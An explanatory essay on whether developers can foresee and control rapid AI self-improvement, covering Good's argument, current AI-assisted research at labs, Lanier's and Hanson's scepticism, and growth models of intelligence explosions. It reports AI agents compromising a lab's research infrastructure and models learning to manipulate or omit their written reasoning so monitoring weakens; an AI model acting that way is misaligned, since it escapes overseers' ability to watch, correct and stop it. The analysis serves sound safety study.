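# Whether AI Developers Can Foresee and Control Rapid AI Self-Improvement

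## The self-improvement loop and two objections to it

AI companies use their existing models to help build the next ones. These models, which are programs that learned their behaviour from data, write code, run experiments and repair the systems used to train other models. Suppose a company lets its current model do most of the work on the successor. The model picks the changes to try, trains trial versions, reads the results and keeps what scores best. For that to be reasonable, the company would need to know roughly what the successor will be able to do, so that it does not give a much stronger system the same passwords and computers as the old one. It would also need to notice if the model had introduced a fault or passed on its own bad behaviour, and be able to stop the process and undo the last step. People disagree about whether any developer can do these things, and those who doubt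 it draw two quite different conclusions.

### Good's argument

The classic argument that such a process could run away comes from a statistician, I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
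3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
4. Each of those machines could design a better one in turn.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good left step 4 implicit. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) states it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: a first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research.

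The argument is weakest around that step. A machine that beats every human designer may still be unable to improve much on itself, and each round might yield less than the one before. Time does not appear anywhere in the five steps either, so they are compatible with an explosion that takes a century. (Growth equations try to fill this gap, by asking how much each gain adds to the next and how long one trip round the loop takes.)

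Good believed that people would have to learn more about the brain, thought or both before they could design such a machine. Even so, he expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and thought his theory would only partly explain its behaviour. He declined to guess what principles would be used in later machines, which earlier machines would design. He hoped to control the machine through its cooperation. The passage, in the longer form that Gizmodo reprinted, ends with a condition that people often omit when they quote it, which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to control it. He still wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

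### The loop as it runs now

In what is now called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, which then do the same. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that the term often means full automation, with no human intervention. Ord uses it much more broadly, even for cases where people still do nearly all the work or where the gains soon stop. Companies differ in the same way, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The broad sense is more useful because it treats automation as a matter of degree and reserves "full" for the extreme. In that sense, the loop is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the reporters that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

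Fast takeoff is the further claim that AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or a few years. Recursive self-improvement could happen without it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which the developer of the Claude models describes its own progress, sketches three futures. In the first, the trend flattens. In the second, people still choose research directions while nearly everything else speeds up. In the third, models build their own successors, and the pace depends on the supply of computing power or how quickly the models find more efficient methods. Anthropic thinks we are heading towards the second. Outside experts at a July 2025 workshop, summarised in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, reached no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or plateau. Their assumptions about how AI research works differed so much that new data might not settle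 the matter, and the organisers concluded that it may be hard to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

The present loop is about half automated. People set the goals, and agents, which are models that can run code and use tools on their own for a while, do much of the rest. Anthropic gives the example of a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same job would ordinarily take two to three days of work. People at the company still make most of the judgments about which problems to work on, whether to believe a result and when to drop an idea.

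The division looks similar at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents produce, and people decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The agents also still need steering. People intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

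The human share of the work limits the pace. If people keep a tenth of the work and do it no faster than before, the whole cannot go more than ten times faster, no matter how fast the agents are. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its agents produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. But review is also where people can catch mistakes, so a company in a hurry has a reason to cut back on the step its control depends on.

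In late 2026, agents do much of the coding and experimenting at the leading companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress there was much faster than before, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors thought most informative. No company has announced a self-improvement loop that runs without people, and OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to reach that point safely.

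### How developers make a large model

A large language model starts as a neural network, which is in essence a very long list of numbers, or weights, that determine how the network turns some text into a guess at what comes next. At first the weights are random and so are the guesses. In the first stage, pretraining, a program shows the network a stretch of text and checks what probability $p$ it gave to the word that actually came next. The error, or loss, is $L = -\log p$, which is close to zero when the network was confident and right and large when it was confident and wrong. The program then shifts every weight $w$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss,

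$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. To guess the next word of a proof or a bug report well, a network has to pick up a good deal about proofs and bugs.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a person, another model, or a program that runs tests scores the attempts. Training then makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. Developers use this method to teach models to reason at length before they answer, and to teach them how to behave by scoring their behaviour against a written specification. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that this kind of scoring can work very well in the average case but can be brittle, because it depends on which situations the training happened to cover.

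Developers choose the shape of the network, the data, the scoring and the amount of computation, but they do not write the model's skills. A model may learn to find security holes even though no line of the training program describes how. Pachocki calls AI "grown more than designed" and describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Developers can forecast one average, the loss, from fitted curves known as scaling laws, but they can't read from it which skills a model will have. To learn that, they have to complete at least a good part of the training and then test the model, usually on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models.

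Testing also has limits. It measures what a system can do, not what it tends to do. A pass shows that the model has the ability, but a model may fail only because the tester prompted it badly. Pachocki adds that current methods improve easily measured skills faster than others, so test scores give a lopsided picture. Tests can also become too easy. METR, a research group that specialises in such measurements, placed one of Anthropic's 2026 models at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. By November, its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they grew.

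### Foresight and control

Foresight is a developer's ability to predict what a system will be able to do and how it will behave. Control is the ability to make the system behave as intended, and to correct or stop it when it does not. A developer can have either one without the other, and OpenAI published an example of each case on the same day in September 2026.

In July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so whatever it had predicted about its agents had not been enough to prevent this. It could still intervene, which is control in the narrower sense of stopping and correcting unwanted behavior after it happens. On July 20 it shut down the service that runs the computing environments for training, then restored it under much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, but only on its latest models intended for release.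 In August, early signs of dangerous hacking ability in one model, Astra, led to further restrictions. The computing power allotted to Astra-class work fell by more than half in a week, but training and experiments on other models took up about 85 percent of what that freed.

The opposite happened with chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces on the way to an answer. OpenAI foresaw a problem and took a precaution early, but is still losing some control. Pachocki recalls that by mid-2023 he and his colleagues were confident, correctly, that they could scale up the training of reasoning models. They also saw early on that people could watch the written reasoning for bad intentions, as long as training never rewarded or punished the reasoning itself, since that might teach a model to hide things. So they hid the reasoning from users in their first such product and have tried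 to keep to that condition since. He says they are nevertheless becoming progressively less able to rely on this monitoring. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. Pachocki hopes that research can repair some of this.

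The faster the loop runs, the more foresight a developer needs, because it has less time to find mistakes before the next model inherits them. If the loop is slow enough, a developer that predicts badly can get by on correcting mistakes as they appear. AISI warns that acceleration could outpace efforts to measure capabilities and test safeguards. Anthropic describes how the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, growing more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

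### Two conclusions from one premise

Both objections start from the premise that developers of complex software and large models lack the foresight and control that self-improvement seems to require.

One objection is that self-improvement will be slow, whether people or machines do the work, because changes to a complicated system break things and nobody can plan a long chain of improvements through parts they do not understand. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has argued this from the experience of programming. Thickstun has a similar view, saying that attempts to have models train better models have brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, says in the same article that companies are now much closer to such leaps. Other sceptics doubt that the companies are being candid. Scientific American quoted Mark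 Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology on the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement, and pointed out that Anthropic had called for a pause days after filing to sell shares to the public. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a company's figures, but it doesn't settle whether the loop can run quickly.

The other objection is that self-improvement may well go fast and that nobody should permit it while foresight is so weak. Aguirre calls it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks full self-improvement could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, and expects it would go badly. Ord worries that capabilities might speed up more than safety research and public deliberation do, that a single system with bad aims could corrupt every system after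 it, and that bigger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable ones cause. He lists possible restrictions, including close monitoring, limits on monthly capability gains, and bans on certain approaches.

Some of this worry comes from inside the companies. Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The case for carrying on is that defence against other people's dangerous AI needs strong models, that an automated researcher could also do safety research, and that one company stopping alone would mostly change which company is ahead. These are reasons to accept a risk, but they do not improve anyone's ability to foresee what will happen.

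The first conclusion assumes that fast improvement requires foresight, while the second assumes only that a developer should have foresight before running a process this dangerous. The same evidence can therefore affect them very differently. Let $f$ be the probability of a fast takeoff and $h$ the probability that a fast takeoff ends in disaster, so that the overall risk is $f \times h$. In an invented example, someone might start at $f = 0.4$ and $h = 0.2$, a risk of 0.08. They then see evidence that developers predict their systems poorly, and conclude that a fast takeoff is half as likely but three times as likely to end in disaster if it happens. The risk rises to $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, so the case for forbidding the attempt is stronger even though a fast takeoff now seems less likely, in line with the first objection. With $h$ at 0.6, $f$ would have to drop below about 0.13 for the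 overall risk to be lower than at the start.

Some evidence of poor foresight does not lower $f$. A software project that runs years late suggests that complicated systems are hard to improve. A model that turns out to have an ability nobody planned is equally good evidence of weak foresight, but it also shows that capability can rise without foresight. Anthropic describes most progress in the field as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If that is accurate, the first objection needs evidence that this trial and error will stop producing improvements, and weak foresight alone is not enough.

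## The objection from programming experience

Programmers who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly tend to argue from the software they have worked on. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, gave an early and unusually complete version of this argument in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He was arguing against colleagues who expected computers to overwhelm humanity by about 2020. They relied on Moore's law, the trend by which the amount of computation a dollar could buy doubled about every 18 months. Lanier accepted the trend but argued, for four reasons, that software would not keep up with it.

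### Lanier's four premises

Someone has to write the first program clever enough to design its successor, and Lanier thought that "humans have given absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software". He expected his opponents to reply that the software would evolve by itself. But researchers had already spent more than a decade trying to breed programs by variation and selection, and although he enjoyed taking part in that work, he thought that none of it had made software better in general. He also doubted that blind evolution was inventive enough, since it had produced excellent claws and fins but never a wheel.

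His second premise is that software is brittle, meaning it "breaks before it bends". One wrong character can stop a program from running. Programmers are therefore reluctant to change old code that newer code depends on, so early designs stay in place long after people have thought of better ones. Lanier hated the Unix operating system in the 1970s and was dismayed that in 2000 the industry was pinning its hopes on Linux, which he considered the same thing under a new name.

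The third premise is that overheads grow with size. Lanier's old laptop had needed about an hour to index his files for searching. Ten years later, his new laptop was far faster but had to run overnight. One reason is that a program that compares every item with every other does four times the work when the number of items doubles. Another is that the parts of a system grow at different rates. Disks had grown faster than the connections to them, so the connections became a bottleneck. Large programs also accumulate old code from different sources, and programmers spend more and more effort making the pieces fit.

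Finally, Lanier argued that the parts of a system that can change fast can't change much. Germs evolve resistance to a drug quickly, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. A programmer can write a small web program in an afternoon, but it will look much like every other small web program. Lanier thought the slow-changing lower layers of a system usually determine the character of the whole system, while some of his colleagues imagined running a neural network on Linux and waiting for faster hardware to make it clever enough to rewrite the operating system.

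Lanier concluded that hardware was not improving fast enough under Moore's law to overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". That exception is easy to miss in such a scornful essay, but it is a large one because it leaves room for a new way of making software.

Lanier also said the matter depends on whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes or because it is difficult by nature. If people are the problem, a machine that programs better than they do can escape it, and each generation can make the next one's job easier. The machine will still run into any difficulty that is in software itself. Lanier leaned towards the second answer, pointing out that natural selection has no human programmers and is still very slow at making large changes, but he admitted that this support was metaphorical. He also observed that programmers in a hurry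 rarely take the time to make things easier for whoever comes next, and he suspected that non-human programmers might have the same failing. An AI company that rewards its agents for finishing tasks quickly could end up with this problem, however good the agents are.

### Raymond on brittleness

Lanier returned to the brittleness of software in a 2006 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. He argued that a small change in a living thing's genes tends to make a small change in its body, so evolution can proceed in small steps. Small changes to software, he wrote in *About this Issue*, too often cause crashes that "teach observers nothing".

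Eric Raymond, a programmer and a leading advocate of open-source software, called this a howler in *Reply to Lanier*, published in Cato Unbound. Changing a single letter of DNA in a gene that lays out the body can badly deform a fruit fly. Raymond argued that biology only looks robust because most of the failures die unseen in the womb. Linux and Mac users had far less trouble with their computers than Windows users did, so he regarded robust software as a difficult engineering problem that people could solve. He warned against drawing large conclusions from Microsoft's incompetence.

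Lanier answered in Cato Unbound's *Kicking Off the Conversation* (2006) that the number of dead embryos was irrelevant. Many mutations can be fatal as long as enough of the others are survivable and similar to one another, because selection can then favor slightly better variants over slightly worse ones. He claimed that software provides too little signal about such small differences and too much noise.

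Lanier's argument is stronger, since a few disastrous mutations don't show that evolution lacks usable ones. But his reply makes brittleness depend on what proportion of changes a program can survive, and neither man measured that. It also makes the time and effort needed to test each change important. If only one change in a thousand is survivable, a programmer who can test a hundred will probably find none, while a machine that can test a million will find about a thousand.

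### Who holds the objection

If working on software teaches people that it resists improvement, experienced programmers should be more sceptical of rapid self-improvement than other forecasters are. Brian Tomasik, a writer who had spent four years as a software engineer at Microsoft, looked for this pattern in *Predictions of AGI Takeoff Speed vs. Years Worked in Commercial Software* (2014). He plotted each forecaster's years in commercial software against whether they expected a "hard" takeoff, too fast for anyone to respond, or a "soft" one. People with little or no commercial experience, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, tended to expect a hard takeoff, while those with about thirty years mostly expected a soft one.

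The chart had 16 people when readers first discussed it, and the page now lists 23. Tomasik made it because he had a hunch that it would show this correlation. He started with people whose views he already knew, then added anyone whose opinion and career he could establish. He calls the chart "not particularly trustworthy", and some of the positions are guesses. On his site, Reducing Suffering, he says he counted Bill Gates's 33 years at Microsoft as about 20, because Gates spent much of that time on business, and inferred Elon Musk's view of takeoff speed from how worried Musk was.

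Readers offered several explanations at the time. Some attributed the pattern to selection and thought that 16 hand-picked people could not show much. One reader found birth years that were easy to look up for nine people and saw that the younger ones expected harder takeoffs, so age might explain the chart as well as experience does. Another suspected availability bias, the habit of judging by whatever comes to mind most easily, because veteran programmers vividly remember how hard it is to improve software, while nobody has any memory of a very capable AI doing it. Others thought that the veterans knew better because they had learned that complicated projects take longer than anyone expects. Expertise and availability bias could both contribute to the pattern. A veteran's memories are good evidence of how hard software is for people, but Lanier left open whether it would be as hard for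 machines.

The labels also hide some agreement. Ben Goertzel, who had led AI companies for over a decade, thought a five-minute hard takeoff was unlikely, but he expected AI to go from slightly below human level to far above it in a few years, a pace most people would now call fast.

More recent evidence points the other way. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies, who build the largest systems. So experience of training models, at least, does not reliably make people doubtful. This sample is also weak. The interviewers invited 182 people, found ten of the 25 through personal networks and referrals, and spoke to only one forecasting researcher, so they could not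 compare engineers with forecasters as Tomasik had tried to. Researchers at AI companies may see evidence that academics don't, but people who expect explosive growth may also be keener to work there.

### Many small improvements or a few insights

The number of people on each side can't settle this. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at length about the mechanism. The institute published their exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

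Hanson asked his readers whether, as investors, they would believe the business plan of a company called UberTool. The company wants money to improve a set of tools that help to improve one another, and it plans to keep working in private until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without having become radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of the future would have helped the team much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

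Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better tools didn't change the engineers' brains, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would also get better at improving itself. He expected the decisive advances to be perhaps ten or so deep insights about how to build a mind, and thought one project might find them and get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson replied that even twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by only about a million ($2^{20}$), and he didn't think that was enough for one AI to take over the world.

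Yudkowsky compared a mind to a car, a machine with a design that someone could get right. Hanson compared it to New York, where the roads and pipes are in the wrong places but few people would leave for an empty, better-planned city. He thought that most of the value lies in the accumulated contents, and that the parts depend on one another so intricately that "you just never know enough to manage a vast redesign". This view is close to Lanier's, and it implies that developers can foresee little beyond the part they are working on. Hanson argued that they don't need to foresee much more, because many competing groups make small changes and copy the ones that work.

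Hanson's view of innovation is compatible with a very fast takeoff across a whole industry, if agents can produce small insights cheaply and in great numbers. He disputed that one project could race ahead of the rest. He had also modelled an economy in which people could run copies of human minds on computers, and found that it might double in size within months.

Yudkowsky asked far more of a developer. In Hanson's summary of his position, an AI might go from weak and unnoticed to overwhelmingly powerful within weeks, and developers could learn little from its behaviour while weak about its values once strong. They would therefore have to choose, before the process started, a design whose values they could predict with almost the certainty of a proof. But Yudkowsky thought the process could run without this understanding, and he used the first nuclear reactor to explain why. In 1942, Enrico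 Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. The reaction sustains itself once each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. Fermi had calculated that this would happen between the 56th and 57th layers, so he had neutron-absorbing rods in place, drew one out in steps, and let the reaction double every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. Someone who knew no physics and kept adding bricks would also have started a chain reaction. If each neutron had led to slightly more new neutrons, the reaction could have doubled every tenth of a second.

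*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate, gives Hanson a slight lead on predictions. He expected designs to converge and improvements to spread between projects, and most of the field has since adopted one type of neural network, the transformer. He also put more weight on computing power than Yudkowsky did. But he had thought well of Cyc, a project to type common-sense facts into a database by hand until a machine knew enough to learn by reading, and Yudkowsky was right that it was a dead end. The review leaves open whether AI progress depends on many small insights or a few large ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as better than its predecessor in a hundred little ways, which sounds like Hanson's view. But one fairly simple design turned out to work for a very wide range of tasks, which is closer to Yudkowsky's. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin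 Hanson*, Hanson still holds that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general.

### Diminishing returns

Later sceptics relied less on the frustrations of programming and more on the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this case in 2018 on the blog of CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. Over more than thirty years, computing power grew exponentially and so did the efficiency of chess algorithms, but the playing strength of chess programs rose in a straight line. Felten thought that designing machines might be similar. If $I$ is a machine's intelligence and its rate of improvement depends only on the logarithm of $I$,

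$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c \log I$$

then a rise in $I$ from 10 to 10,000 makes progress only four times faster, and intelligence grows barely faster than a straight line. He admitted that nobody can know whether machine design works this way, but thought it very plausible, and he put the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion.

The chess record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Elo, the scale of playing strength, is logarithmic. A lead of $d$ points corresponds to odds of $10^{d/400}$ to 1 in the stronger player's favour, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Returns that diminish when measured in points therefore don't diminish when measured in odds. For self-improvement, the relevant measure is how much sooner each improvement leads to the next, and the chess record can't provide it because chess programs don't design their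 successors.

Steve Newman, a programmer who co-founded the start-up behind Google Docs, argued more cautiously in 2023. He described a case in which ten million copies of a model with an IQ of 180 design a successor with an IQ of 190, ten million copies of that successor design one that reaches 195, and the gain keeps halving. The models would keep improving but never exceed 200. Newman meant this as an illustration that a feedback loop can level off instead of accelerating, not as a prediction. He saw reasons why it might level off, such as a shortage of training data from anyone smarter than humans. He also cited the programmers' rule that everything takes longer than expected, even when the estimate already allows for delays.

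Newman is right that a loop can die out. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion once AI does all the research. They rely on limited data and simplified models, and they find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent one. This evidence from AI research is still better than an analogy with chess, and it suggests that Felten's version is too pessimistic about the returns.

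### From written programs to trained models

Lanier's premise that someone must write the first clever program has held up least well. People wrote the programs that train models, but the models learned their skills from data, and training on this scale is a good candidate for the unforeseen achievement he allowed for. Models now also write software. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, in which the AI-written share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026.

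Some software is still brittle, but trained models are less so. Training makes small changes to a model's weights, and it works only because these changes usually have small effects. Lanier said that software lacked this property. The 2023 review of the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate mentions that developers who adapt one image-generating model in two different ways can sometimes average the two sets of weights to get a third model that works. Averaging the code of two word processors would not produce a working program. So at least part of the answer to Lanier's question is that the brittleness belonged to hand-written code, and other kinds of software need not be brittle.

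The code around the models is still written by hand, or by agents in the same languages, and it still breaks in the old way. The obscure setting that crashed Anthropic's training jobs caused a kind of failure that any programmer in 2000 would have recognized. Developers have also given up understanding in exchange for smoothness. Lanier complained that many AI researchers hoped to see useful software evolve and no longer much cared how it worked. When a trained network fails, there is no faulty line for a programmer to find, as there is in brittle code. This loss of understanding gives little reason to think progress will be slow, but considerable reason for developers to be wary of letting it go fast.

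Developers still face overheads, but instead of an overnight index they now wait for training runs that can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic's agents also now produce more work than people can review, much as Lanier's disk outgrew its connection. These bottlenecks could slow self-improvement considerably.

Lanier's claim about fast and slow layers is the hardest to judge. Large models do run on Linux, as his colleagues imagined, and they became far more capable without anyone replacing it, so the old layer did not hold them back as he expected. But developing a model also involves a slow stage, pretraining, followed by further training that can be much quicker. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining, though they say it is unclear how far this can go. If Lanier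 was right about fast layers, these gains should soon run out, and each large improvement would have to wait months for another pretraining run.

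## What models of rapid growth assume about developers

Sceptics of fast self-improvement think the difficulty of finding improvements will grow faster than AI's ability to find them. Economists already had equations for a similar pattern in technology generally, where each discovery helps with the next but people make the easy ones first. Several researchers have applied these equations to AI research. The equations are short enough to check whether each term depends on developers understanding what they build.

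### A contest between two effects

Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI may develop, gives a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month. After two months, its two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the third takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. In this case, progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling.

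If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the second doubling takes a month and a half and the third just over a month. The times shrink quickly enough that their total never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. Improvements get harder to find in both versions. Because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up if the number of papers per doubling grows by less than a factor of two and slows down if it grows by more.

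The standard model has the same logic with continuous quantities. Ord takes it from a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work the AI does per unit of computation, and let $L$ be the amount of research labour. Efficiency then grows at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The constant $\delta$ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. At $\lambda = 0.6$, twice as many researchers get only about 1.5 times as much done. The number $\beta$, which is above 0, measures how much harder ideas become to find as $A$ grows. If labour stays the same, each doubling of $A$ divides its percentage growth rate by $2^{\beta}$.

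With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth would therefore keep falling. The feedback starts when AI does the research. Total labour is then the computation that the developer gives to research, $C$, multiplied by the work that each unit of it does:

$$L = CA$$

Putting this into the first equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

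If $C$ stays fixed, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to efficiency raised to the power $1+\lambda-\beta$, called the growth exponent. When the exponent is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. Above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and below 1 it is slower. The exponent is above 1 when $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, which means the extra labour speeds up progress by more than the loss of easy ideas slows it.

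In this model, $A$ measures how cheaply AI works and does not directly measure its intelligence, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

Ord and Forethought use $r$ for different quantities. Ord's $r$ is the growth exponent, while Forethought's is the returns to software research, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the symbols above, Forethought's $r$ is $\lambda/\beta$. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether growth speeds up, but confusing them can give a considerably wrong estimate of how quickly. In the faster version of the papers example, Forethought's $r$ is about 1.7 and the growth exponent is about 1.4.

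### Ten doublings

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, roughly Forethought's estimate of the recent pace. If the growth exponent is $m$, each doubling takes $2^{1-m}$ times as long as the one before. At an exponent of 1.2 this factor is 0.87, so the second doubling takes 5.2 months and the tenth takes 1.7. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times more efficient, take about 35 months. They take 60 months at an exponent of 1.0 and 121 months at 0.8.

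If the developer spends two months testing each improved system before starting work on the next one, ten rounds of testing add 20 months whatever the exponent is. With an exponent of 1.2, the total rises from 35 months to 55. By the tenth doubling, testing takes longer than the research.

The six-month doubling time applies when people do most of the work. If AI took over all of it, progress would probably speed up sharply before any feedback had time to build up. The last two columns below assume an eightfold speedup, the central guess in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), so the first doubling takes about three weeks. All totals are in months.

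| Growth exponent | Ten doublings, first in six months | With a two-month check each time | Ten doublings, eight times faster | With a two-month check each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 35 | 55 | 4 | 24 |
| 1.0 | 60 | 80 | 8 | 28 |
| 0.8 | 121 | 141 | 15 | 35 |

After the jump, a thousandfold improvement takes 15 months without checks even at an exponent of 0.8, where each doubling is slower than the last, so progress can be fast without an explosive exponent. The checks also matter far more after the jump. At an exponent of 1.2, they take up 20 of the 24 months, and dropping them would save more time than raising the exponent from 0.8 to 1.2. The developer can choose how long to test, even though it cannot choose how hard the next idea is to find.

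### Why the length of each round matters

At an exponent of 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 46 months if nothing checked the growth. On a graph, the curve would climb towards a vertical line at that point, called a vertical asymptote or singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real process to get there. Something would stop it first, but a model of this shape still suggests a period in which events move too fast for anyone to respond.

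Ord's main result in 2026 was that growth with a vertical asymptote, where capability becomes infinite by a finite date, is harder to get than the standard equation suggests. In that equation, each improvement immediately contributes to further improvement. A real developer has to find a change, build it into a system and put that system to work on the next change. The time this round takes is the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is also finite. Even if capability roughly squared in every round, which is much faster than exponential growth, the curve would have no vertical asymptote.

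Let $T_n$ be the length of the $n$th round and $\Delta A_n$ the gain it brings. Ord proves that growth reaches a vertical asymptote if, and only if,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

The rounds must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, and the gains must add up without limit. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the first condition, since they add up to two years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit. Enormous gains per round cannot make up for rounds that shrink too slowly, while small gains are enough if the rounds shrink fast enough.

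Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades, and better pretraining takes months. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but that changes only a small part of the system, so he expects such gains to run out quickly. He therefore pictures an explosion in which growth speeds up while generation times shrink, settles into a very fast exponential when they can't shrink any further, and finally levels off.

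The two-month check has the same effect in the worked example. At an exponent of 1.2, the time per doubling falls towards two months but never below it, which caps growth at six doublings, or 64-fold, a year. The cap holds only if the developer checks after every doubling. A developer that waits for a larger gain before each check will go faster, but its testers will face a bigger and less familiar change each time.

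Even a capped process could be worryingly fast. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into each year. His theorem is a good reason to distrust forecasts of near-infinite growth, but it doesn't mean developers would have much more time to understand their systems.

### What the estimates rest on

All of this depends on numbers that nobody can measure directly, so Forethought's first report estimated them from past progress. From 2012 to 2022, the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell, and researchers at Epoch AI compared this with the growth in the number of people in the field. They found that efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Their central figures for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer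 chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought put the returns for AI software between 1 and 4, then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because an explosion in software alone would have no new hardware for experiments.

*How quick and big*, Forethought's follow-up by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, turned this into a forecast. It estimates how far software would progress on a fixed stock of computers once AI can do all AI research. Since experiments need computation as well as labour, it adds a third number, $\alpha$, for the share of progress that comes from labour. The growth exponent becomes $1+\lambda\alpha-\beta$ and the returns become $\lambda\alpha/\beta$. The central values are $\lambda = 0.6$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, which give returns of 1.2 but a growth exponent of only 1.05. In the example where the first doubling takes six months and there are no checks,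 ten doublings would take about 52 months at an exponent of 1.05. Mistaking the 1.2 for the exponent would make that estimate more than a year too short.

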